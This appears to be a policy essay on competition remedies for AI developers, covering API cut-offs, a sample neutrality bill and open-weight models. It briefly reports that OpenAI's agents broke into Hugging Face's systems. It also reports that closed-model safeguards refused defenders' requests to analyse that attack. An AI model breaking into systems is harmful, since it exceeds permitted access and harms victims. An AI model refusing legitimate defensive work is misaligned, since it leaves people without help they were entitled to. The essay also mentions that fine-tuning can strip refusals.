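# Forcing AI Developers to Share Models: Competition Remedies and the Spread of Dangerous Capabilities

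## What an access mandate is and why competition authorities consider one

An access mandate is a legal duty on the developer of an AI model to give other firms, including competitors, some form of access to that model. The duty may be as modest as serving rivals on the same terms as other customers, or it may go as far as a forced licence or the release of the model itself. In *AI Neutrality*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) trace such duties from fourteenth-century English inns through transport and telephone networks to broadband, and want to extend them to AI. But some AI models can help people break into computer networks or work with dangerous pathogens, and anyone who gains access to such a model may gain that help too.

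### How a model is trained, stored and served

The mandates under discussion concern foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples. Such a model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model predicts well enough to answer questions and write software.

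Developers call this costly first stage pretraining. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, as further training on data for a particular task. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft discharge letters. Fine-tuning can also add a skill that the developer left out, or remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

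The finished weights are computer files. Anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run the model, alter it and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Some developers publish their weights for download, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek has done with its models. These are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request, and the developer runs the model, returns the answer and charges for it. Because every request goes through these servers, the developer can log, filter, slow or refuse it.

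API access still lets a firm copy some of a strong model's abilities without getting its weights, through a process called distillation. The firm puts a great many questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers. Vipra and Korinek mention an early case, Alpaca, an open model whose makers trained it on the outputs of a closed one.

### Why the market may concentrate

Training a model costs a fixed sum, F, however many customers use it. Each request adds a small cost, c. The average cost over q requests is F/q + c, which falls as q grows, so the developer with the most business can undercut its rivals. Chips, data and skilled researchers are also scarce. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, though they expect lively competition among weaker models. The argument weakens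 as c rises, and c is higher for software agents that work for hours on one task, because they use far more computing than a chatbot's reply does.

Holyoak (2025), in *Antitrust and AI*, made a similar forecast while a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, though she spoke for herself. She saw fierce competition at the time, but warned of a strategy that economists call "open early, closed late", in which a firm attracts outside developers with generous access, becomes dominant partly through their work, and then restricts access or charges more for it.

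Vertical integration can give a company a motive for foreclosure, meaning conduct that shuts rivals out of a market or raises their costs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips, rent out computing power, offer models and sell applications, and all three have invested billions in Anthropic, OpenAI or both. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding tools that compete with tools made by their own API customers.

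Four developers received nearly all spending on model APIs in 2025, according to Ramzanali and Rajan: Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. The numbers come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic over several funding rounds, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). Ramzanali and Rajan put the size of this market at $37 billion, but that seems to be Menlo's total for all business spending on generative AI, more than half of which went to applications (Menlo Ventures, 2025). A year later, Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) put Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. That report used a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business daily.

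The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of sellers' market shares. The three largest sellers alone account for about 2,800 points in 2025 and 4,100 in 2026. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Other counts disagree about who leads. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models around the end of 2025. That survey covered 100 chief information officers, as EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* notes, and they expected OpenAI to keep 53% in 2026. Records of actual payments are closer to Menlo's figures. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), using data from the payments company Ramp, found 42.4% of businesses paying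 Anthropic and 39.5% paying OpenAI, though this counts customers, not dollars. Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to many models, recorded Anthropic receiving 65.1% of spending in July 2026 with 30% of the volume, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'*. Sources other than Menlo, which is an Anthropic investor, therefore support Anthropic's rise to first place, but they don't confirm Menlo's exact percentages. An authority building a case would have to demand the sellers' revenue figures.

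Some scholars think that such shares mean little in so young a market. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, points out that digital markets often change leaders suddenly, as when the iPhone and Android displaced Nokia and BlackBerry, which had looked unbeatable in mobile phones. He finds no layer of the AI industry with a single supplier. He cites an estimate that investors had put $98.7 billion into independent developers of general models by August 2025. Free open-weight models add pressure on developers who charge. The record of technical leadership fits his account. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023 and that no later model has led for even a third as long. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead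 lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

However, that count is of models, so it rises even when a developer overtakes its own model. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which set successively higher scores between December 2025 and April 2026. Ramzanali and Rajan also doubt that turnover protects customers. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a monopolist's power for some months, long enough to ruin a start-up that depends on it.

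Menlo's own data partly support both sides. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that OpenAI's share of business usage fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, so its early lead did not last. Yet the two largest sellers' combined share of API spending rose from 67% to 86% in the following survey year. Open-weight models have grown to 19% of usage but account for only 4% of spending, largely because they are cheap. 岳 gives their average price as $0.13 per million tokens (word fragments), against $0.70 for closed models. Customers therefore have alternatives, but they have increasingly chosen two firms for the work they pay most for.

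### Four legal routes to a mandate

**A remedy after proven monopolisation.** Under section 2 of the US Sherman Act, a court can order a firm to share something only after a government agency or an injured firm proves that the defendant holds monopoly power and won or kept it by excluding rivals. Ramzanali and Rajan accept this route but complain that it is slow and costly and binds only one developer at a time. Anthropic's 55% share would also be weak evidence of monopoly power, since US courts seldom infer it from a share much below two thirds. The plaintiff must first persuade the court to accept a definition of the market, which Holyoak regards as difficult for AI because a foundation model may compete with search engines, photo editors and data-analysis software simultaneously.

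Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. Since the *AKZO* judgment of 1991, the EU courts have generally presumed that a firm is dominant if it has a lasting market share of 50%. The European Commission can find an abuse and order the firm to supply its rivals by its own decision, which the firm can then challenge in court. National authorities can also apply Article 102. In December 2025, Italy's authority used it to issue an interim order requiring Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots.

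**Advance rules for designated platforms.** A legislature lists the duties, and an authority designates the firms powerful enough to bear them. The duties then apply without proof of past wrongdoing. The EU's Digital Markets Act and a British act of 2024 both work this way. The EU act's list of services, as passed in 2022, includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing but not foundation models, so a model developer would come under the act only through a listed service or after an amendment. In the United States, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill that Congress has not passed, would have had the FTC and the Department of Justice jointly designate platforms.

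**New legislation for AI.** Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute that would require every provider of foundation models to treat similarly situated customers alike, whether or not the provider has been designated or proven dominant. This is the quickest way to cover a whole industry, but it would also burden small providers on whom nobody depends. They also consider an FTC rule under the agency's existing powers over unfair competition, which they expect would end in litigation. The FTC may not want to write one, since Holyoak describes the US antitrust agencies as enforcers that are reluctant to write rules in advance about how firms compete.

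### When a refusal to deal is unlawful

In both American and European cases, even a powerful firm may choose its customers, with narrow exceptions.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, stopped selling a joint lift ticket that it had offered for years with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell that rival its lift tickets even at the full retail price. The US Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales and could not give a good business reason. *Trinko* (2004) narrowed that ruling. Verizon had given rival telephone companies poor service, although telecommunications law required it to share its network with them. The Court found no antitrust violation because Verizon had never chosen to deal with these rivals and did not sell the service in question to the public. The Court placed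 *Aspen* near the outer limit of liability and warned that forced sharing can discourage investment and requires judges to set prices.

The leading European test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper sought a place in a dominant publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if three things are true:

1. access is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute;
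2. the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks;
3. the refusal has no objective justification.

The newspaper could use the post and the shops, so its claim failed. *Microsoft* (2007) concerned the technical information that rival server software needed to work with Windows. An EU court was less strict in that case and treated a risk to effective competition as enough. Because intellectual property was at stake, Microsoft's refusal to share the information also had to hold back a new product or technical progress that consumers would want, and the court found that it did.

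Withdrawing access is easier to challenge in court than refusing it from the start. Past dealing shows that supply was feasible and presumably profitable, so ending it suddenly looks like giving up profit to exclude a rival. It also leaves a contract with a price, so a judge need not invent terms. European law has treated such cases severely since *Commercial Solvents* (1974), in which a supplier of a raw material cut off an existing customer after deciding to make the customer's product itself. Anthropic's 2025 decision to cut off Windsurf, a coding tool then in takeover talks with OpenAI, somewhat resembles that case, if one assumes that Anthropic was dominant.

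The advantage has limits in the United States. In the FTC's case against Facebook, a federal judge held in 2021 that a general policy of denying competing apps access to its API was lawful, and that the specific cut-offs that might have been illegal were too old for an injunction. EU law has moved the other way. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement for a platform that its owner had built with outside developers in mind, while allowing refusals that protect the platform's security. An API on general sale resembles such a platform, but weights that a developer has never licensed do not, so a claim to them would have to meet the older, stricter tests. Indispensability would be hard to show when several capable models are on the market.

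### Hazardous capabilities and two opposed worries

A hazardous capability is an ability of a model that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, chiefly in cyberattack, biology or chemistry. Examples include finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing code that exploits it, or guiding a person with modest training past the steps at which attempts to produce a pathogen usually fail. Whether the help is material depends on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. A model that only repeats a textbook adds little. Many of these abilities also have legitimate uses. Engineers have to find a software flaw before they can repair it, so a developer who removed that skill from a model would also make the model less useful to them.

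Developers therefore rely heavily on controlling who uses a model and for what. An API gives them imperfect control over this, but anyone else who holds the weights can decide which safeguards to keep.

Competition officials worry that only a few firms will hold the technology, while security specialists fear its spread to a great many people. In an early account of this conflict, Vipra and Korinek argue that a market with few producers may give each of them more reason to invest in safety, whereas competition can push firms to release products sooner and spend less on testing. Open models reduce concentration but make abuse easier. Concentration is also dangerous, because a fault in a model that the whole economy relies on would appear everywhere at once, and a dominant producer can gain undue influence over its regulators.

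How much the two worries conflict depends on the mandate. If it requires only equal terms for a model already on general sale, a rival gains little that it could not already have bought, and the developer can still monitor for misuse. An order to hand over the weights would end that control. The hardest cases involve a model that the developer uses in its own products but withholds from general sale, citing safety. The refusal may be a sincere precaution, an attempt to exclude competitors, or both, and the authority will have to rely largely on the developer's own evidence to find out.

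## Cut-offs of API access and the proposed duty to serve rivals on equal terms

Since 2025, leading developers have withdrawn their models from business customers, or threatened to. In the best-known cases, the customer was a rival, belonged to one, or seemed about to join one. These disputes are the main evidence that an access mandate would solve a real problem.

### The cut-offs and the reasons for them

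The default model in Windsurf's coding tool was a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025, Windsurf's revenue was running at $100 million a year and OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company for about $3 billion. In early May, reporters learned that the two companies had agreed. Less than a month later, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would withdraw several Claude models within five days. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* describes how Windsurf ended free and trial users' direct access to those models and cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Some users left for competing tools.

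A spokesperson for Anthropic said the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said more bluntly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still independent at the time. The sale to OpenAI then collapsed, and another start-up, Cognition, bought most of the company. By November 2025, Windsurf's default model was again based on Claude. This sequence fits Kaplan's reluctance to supply OpenAI better than it fits a shortage of computing power, although Anthropic was also adding capacity in those months.

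Anthropic's next dispute was with OpenAI itself. On 1 August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access earlier that week (quoted in Slashdot, *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*). Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, while preparing GPT-5, and that its terms forbid customers from building competing products or training competing models. OpenAI replied that it had been testing and benchmarking, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). It called this industry practice and added that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the companies disagreed mainly about what else a competitor may do with a model.

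In January 2026, Anthropic stopped developers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor, a popular coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan object that Anthropic was blocking a customer of its own customer, Cursor.

SpaceX, which already owned xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the last day and refused to provide its upcoming model, Astra, at all. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also wrote that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used Astra. Its contract with Cursor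 allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off on 12 November, but extended access without naming a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and to add Astra. The deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but the companies have not published the terms. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data-centre capacity.

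### Whether the Cursor cut-off would have foreclosed anyone

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI's models accounted for roughly 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. A supplier can shut a customer out of a market only if the customer cannot replace what it loses. If the users behind half of that traffic had left Cursor and the rest had switched to another model, Cursor would have lost 2.5% of its traffic, which is only a nuisance. Cursor also had replacements ready. It had released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI unit in July and offered it on every plan, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

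The 5% is a rough figure from someone who had reason to reassure his customers, and "traffic" might mean requests, tokens or users. It also covers only the models Cursor already had, not the better one OpenAI was withholding. But even if the true share were three times as high, 85% of Cursor's traffic would not have depended on OpenAI.

OpenAI's motive is easier to establish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), Cursor's users could have paid OpenAI directly after the cut-off and entered their own API key, which would have worked for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete or background agents. They could also have installed Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, inside Cursor. Both options would have moved business from Cursor to OpenAI. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued for this reason that the withdrawal turned model access into a competitive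 tool and strengthened Codex. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from excluding Cursor, but probably lacked the power to do it.

Windsurf was much more exposed than Cursor. Its default model was Claude, and it had five days to adapt while Cursor had 76, but it also survived. The cases establish that a developer can hurt a dependent customer at short notice, but that harm falls short of foreclosure.

The threat of a cut-off may do more damage than a cut-off itself. A start-up that has seen what happened to Windsurf may decide not to build a tool that competes with its supplier, and investors may decide not to fund one. A 5% traffic share does not measure that loss, and no source has tried to estimate it. Small companies also have less bargaining power. SpaceX obtained a new contract within about three months without any regulator's help, which a company of twenty people could hardly expect to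 do.

### The sample bill in *AI Neutrality*, clause by clause

Ramzanali and Rajan end their paper with a sample bill. It would cover anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, and anyone who owns or controls such a provider, regardless of size, revenue or market share. The bill defines a foundation model as a component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The body of the paper uses the usual, narrower definition, which Congress would do better to adopt.

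The central clause would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. It would cover charges, including discounts and free trials, and service, including access, speed, rate limits, reliability and which model versions a customer may use. The coverage of versions would have mattered to Cursor, since OpenAI intended to withhold Astra from it while selling the model to others.

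The bill does not define "similarly situated", although most disputes would depend on what those words mean. Ramzanali and Rajan took their wording from section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress wrote for telephone companies. Courts applying that section ask whether two services are alike, whether the terms differ and whether the difference is reasonable, and they generally expect the company to justify the difference. If courts treated AI the same way, a customer's volume, payment record, verified identity and history of misuse would be sensible grounds for different terms. The duty would have little effect unless ownership by a competitor were excluded as a ground.

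Customers that the provider owns, has invested in or has a partnership with also count, as do customers that have invested in the provider. The aim is to stop a developer from favouring companies it has ties to. In the paper, Ramzanali and Rajan want the rule to cover the provider's own use of its model too, but the bill mentions only customers. Claude Code is an Anthropic product, not a customer, so Anthropic could argue that it may give Claude Code a faster or newer model than it sells to Cursor. A legislator who wants to prevent this should name in-house products in the text.

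The bill then bans several specific practices. A provider could not:

- bundle model access with a product that the model does not need;
- favour affiliated companies when computing power is scarce;
- charge customers for switching models or for using several at once;
- use confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with it.

The ban on bundles is so strict that it would seem to stop a cloud company from selling storage and model access together at a discount, even if customers could also buy each separately.

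Providers would also have to publish their prices, discounts, quality-of-service policies and rules for denying service, so customers could see whether others were getting a better deal. But three large sellers could also see one another's discounts, which tends to weaken price competition.

A provider could still offer different tiers of service at different prices if they did not discriminate unreasonably. It could also refuse companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on certain government security and sanctions lists. The exception for misuse appears to contain a drafting mistake. As printed, the bill would not "require" a provider to protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity. Read literally, that frees the provider from a duty to guard against misuse, when it should let the provider refuse service to prevent misuse. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly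 intend to allow such refusals, because their paper calls for exceptions where misuse creates fraud or security risks. The bill should say that nothing in it prevents reasonable measures against such misuse.

In May 2026, Ramzanali made a shorter case for the same duty in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), written with Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules. They would bar a provider from cutting off a customer because the two compete elsewhere, and from building copycat products from customers' data. They mention no security exception, so a provider with a safety reason would have to argue that its refusal was not "unjust". They also expected problems at Cursor, but from Cursor and xAI favouring each other rather than from an outside supplier leaving.

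### Net neutrality and public utilities as models

Tim Wu, a law professor, proposed net neutrality in 2003 as a rule for broadband companies, some of which were blocking or slowing services that competed with their own. An AI developer is in a similar position when it sells a coding tool and also supplies models to the makers of rival tools.

But the two industries also differ. A household usually has one broadband line, whereas a coding tool can send each request to a different model. A broadband company can carry data without knowing its contents, but a model developer has to examine requests to catch misuse, since its own model writes the answers. Net neutrality rules have also usually banned paid fast lanes, which Ramzanali and Rajan would allow if any similar customer could buy them. Their proposal is therefore closer to the old telephone rule whose wording they borrowed.

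The history of net neutrality is another reason to prefer legislation to agency rules. The FCC adopted its latest net neutrality rules in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025 because Congress had not given the agency the power to issue them. California's net neutrality statute survived a challenge in 2022, and Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that states could likewise pass AI neutrality laws.

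Narechania and Sitaraman, two law professors whom Ramzanali and Rajan cite, argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that if the market supports only a few model developers, competition will not protect the businesses that depend on them from high prices, poor service or self-preferencing. The United States has dealt with this problem in railways, electricity and telephones through public-utility regulation. The tools of such regulation include a duty of equal treatment, limits on prices, a ban on running both the network and the businesses that use it, and a public alternative.

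The other tools matter because equal prices can still exclude a rival. For example, a developer might charge $10 for API access for one coding task when running the model costs it $3, the rest of the coding tool costs $1 and users pay $8. An independent toolmaker would spend $11 and lose $3 on each task. The developer would spend only $4 and earn $4 with its own tool, because the API price is a payment from one of its departments to another. The developer charges both tools the same API price, so it has not discriminated. Economists call this a margin squeeze. A utility regulator could stop it by capping the API price or separating the two businesses, but the sample bill does neither.

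### Three refusals under the duty

If a provider cut off a coding tool that a rival developer was about to buy, the tool's owner would have to show that the provider still served other tools of similar size and record. This would be easy because tools advertise the models they offer. The provider would then have to justify the difference in treatment. Ramzanali and Rajan believe that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule, and Kaplan's remark about OpenAI would be damaging evidence. A shortage of computing power would be a better defence. Anthropic's chief executive said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen about eightyfold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Even so, Anthropic would need to explain why it cut one tool's supply so sharply instead of limiting all of them in proportion.

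OpenAI would have had a stronger defence against Cursor because OpenAI relied on broken contracts. But those contracts were those of Cursor's new sister companies, and OpenAI named no breach by Cursor itself in nearly four years of working together.

Suppose a customer who has supplied only an email address and a credit card asks for code to break into a particular company's server. The customer may be a criminal or a security tester the company hired. The provider refuses to help until the customer proves its identity and shows the company's permission. If a security firm has passed those checks, the provider knows whom to hold responsible. To win, the refused customer would have to show that the provider had helped others who were equally unverified, or that the checks had no sensible connection to the danger. The provider would produce its published policy and records showing that it applied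 the same checks to companies in which it had invested. Providers could continue to release dangerous features in stages to vetted users on those terms, once Congress had repaired the misuse exception.

Suspected distillation is harder to judge, because a customer that sends millions of varied questions may be training a rival model or just testing an ordinary product. The provider has the logs but cannot see how the answers are used, and the customer will not want to show its training records to a competitor. Whichever company has the burden of proof will therefore often lose. A workable rule might let the provider limit bulk use on reasonable suspicion, while normal use continues and an independent expert inspects both companies' records. The misuse exception would cover a customer that concealed itself with false accounts, but perhaps not one that openly broke a contract term.

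Anthropic's terms forbid customers not only to distill its models but also to build any competing product or service. If Anthropic could enforce the ban on competing products against every maker of coding tools, the duty to serve rivals would be useless.

### Pretexts in both directions

A developer can give a safety reason for a commercial decision. An investigator would look at the timing, whether the developer also refused others who posed the same risk, and whether a milder step would have worked. OpenAI's conduct towards Cursor is ambiguous on all of these. It gave notice about two weeks after the sale closed, but its contract allowed only a limited time to cancel. It would have let Cursor's users keep calling its models with their own keys, so some answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned, though presumably far fewer. It withheld Astra in August and agreed to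 supply it in December. While the terms stay secret, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the new protections dealt with the risk or the risk was never the main reason.

The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. A customer refused on safety grounds can call the reason a pretext and ask a court to order the provider to serve it while the case continues. The provider may serve a customer it distrusts rather than risk paying damages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the provider sees a 2% chance that the customer is planning an attack that would cost the public $5 billion, of which the provider would have to pay $50 million. Refusing an innocent customer would cost the provider $10 million in damages. The provider's expected cost is then 98% of $10 million, or $9.8 million, if it refuses, and 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, if it serves the customer. A provider that counts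 only its own money will serve the customer, although the expected harm to the public is $100 million.

Protecting providers who refuse in good faith would reduce this pressure, but it would also make it easier for providers to refuse on a pretext. A better procedure would let the provider suspend service at once, require written reasons within a few days and send the dispute to a specialist who could read the logs in confidence. The sample bill has no such procedure. Ramzanali and Rajan leave enforcement to a fuller bill, which might rely on the FTC, the FCC or a new regulator and could also allow private lawsuits.

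### Objections to the duty

The oldest objection to any access duty is that companies will invest less if they must share the results with competitors. A new model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been losing billions. But a neutrality duty would burden a developer much less than a forced licence. The developer keeps its weights, sets its own price and earns money from every rival it serves. It loses the extra profit its own applications could make if it hobbled its rivals' applications. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that application makers would invest more once they no longer feared a cut-off, but no one has measured the effect on either developers' or application makers' investment.

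The objection applies more strongly to the companies that finance developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google gained close commercial ties in return for their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, for instance, was OpenAI's only cloud supplier for several years. The bill would forbid a developer to favour a customer that had invested in it, so a cloud company would have less reason to fund the next challenger. Exempting small developers would remove most of this problem.

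Critics also doubt that courts can set fair prices, a worry the Supreme Court raised in *Trinko*. A judge enforcing equal treatment can usually avoid setting a price by copying the one in a comparable customer's contract. This works for an API with a public price list, but it works badly for the custom contracts that OpenAI says it typically uses with large partners. It doesn't work at all if the model is used only in the developer's own product.

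The most persuasive objection is that customers can protect themselves by using several suppliers at once (multi-homing). Windsurf listed more than 20 models in November 2025, and Cursor hardly depended on OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan's warning about serial monopoly answers this convincingly for a tool built around one model, as Windsurf was, but much less so for a large tool with many suppliers. A narrower rule might therefore achieve most of what they want. It could require perhaps 90 days' notice before a cut-off, except in a security emergency, and ban charges for switching or for using several models. Windsurf would then have had three months to adapt instead of five days, and courts would not have had to decide which customers were alike.

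In Europe, the Digital Markets Act prohibits self-preferencing, tying and discriminatory access on the platforms it covers. But Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026 that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. Their report doesn't give the Commission's reasons. A European start-up that loses its API access must therefore usually rely on its contract or on Article 102. The EU's rules on switching between cloud providers are no substitute because, as Constantin notes, they protect customers who choose to leave a provider, not those whose provider cuts them off.

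## Proposals to open model weights for the sake of competition

A toolmaker that runs a model on its own servers cannot lose access to it the way Windsurf lost access to Claude. Some people who worry about concentration therefore prefer open weights to disputes over API terms. Most of their proposals only encourage developers to publish weights, but one would make publication a condition of an antitrust exemption. A court or legislature could also, in principle, order publication.

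### What American competition officials said

On 10 July 2024, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published a blog post, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models". They compared such models to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta founded, quoted their conclusion that open weights could drive innovation, cut costs, give consumers more choice and "generally benefit the public". The staff also expected better privacy and security from models that run on a person's own device, but conceded that lower costs and barriers would help people who use AI for "spam, scams, and other harmful uses".

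Those last passages reappear in *Comments of Andy Jung* (Jung, 2024), a short speech given at an FTC meeting three weeks later. Jung, who worked for TechFreedom, a think tank usually wary of new technology regulation, praised the staff. He directed his criticism at SB 1047, a California bill that he said would punish well-meaning developers when others misused their models. He thought the FTC's existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices were enough. Those powers are suited to pursuing a company that defrauds American consumers, but they would do little against an anonymous attacker abroad.

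Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, gave a fuller account on 25 July at Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), she said that a start-up using published weights can spend its money on a product instead of on training a model, and that no model owner can ruin it by suddenly raising the price of API access. She then named three difficulties. First, developers may open their models early and close them later, a strategy that Holyoak later warned of too and that the FTC accused Facebook of using against the makers of outside apps. Second, a licence may forbid users to compete seriously with the developer. Third, criminals may use open models, for instance to clone voices for fraud or to make sexual images of people without their consent.

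Neither Khan nor the staff proposed forcing any developer to publish anything. The measures Khan listed were a ban on non-compete clauses, merger enforcement, a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and action against firms that quietly change their terms to collect more data. Her examples of misuse did not include cyberattacks or pathogens, so her support for open weights is weak evidence of her view on models with hazardous capabilities.

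Meta's record partly tests Khan's warning about closing later. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, since revised) recounts that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but offered Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own applications and an API. The change affects outside developers less than losing access to Facebook, which could cut off an app overnight, because anyone who had downloaded Llama still has it and loses only the successor. The paper also points out that the reusable tools people build around an open model can make it easier to adopt a competitor's model later, which weakens the lock-in Khan feared.

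Licences have been a more persistent problem. Llama's licence required the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, by contrast, allow almost any use. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, reports that among open-weight models with more than 20 billion parameters (weights), 81% of the Chinese ones carry one of these two licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

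The FTC removed its staff's post in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which relied on reporting by WIRED. Gizmodo said the post argued that AI models *should* be open, a stronger claim than any in the passages that others quoted. The removal probably did not signal a change of policy on open weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan had encouraged companies to publish them a few months earlier, and Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, said much the same as the FTC staff that same month. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reports her argument that a truly open model, "if done correctly", gives start-ups a key input and so removes a significant barrier to entry.

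### The industry letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, policymakers in Washington were debating whether to restrict open weights. The White House had accused a Chinese start-up of stealing capabilities from an American developer, and Congress was considering sanctions. On 24 July, a group of companies replied with Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*.

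The signatories argued that if many organisations can run and adapt a model, rivalry increases among chip makers, cloud providers and application makers as well as among developers, and customers can keep what they have built when they change suppliers. They admitted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but answered that defenders against cyberattack need models as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had just faced this problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack, and they finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

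The letter asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and tests, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft. It does not call for a duty to publish, and it is easy to see why from the list of signatories. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX all sell their best models without releasing the weights, so a duty to publish could harm them greatly, while permission to publish does them no harm.

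Other signatories profit no matter who trains the models. As AI News noted, Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell more computing and services when customers have more models to run. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers that models run on. Cognition, Windsurf's new owner, would like cheap models that no supplier can withdraw.

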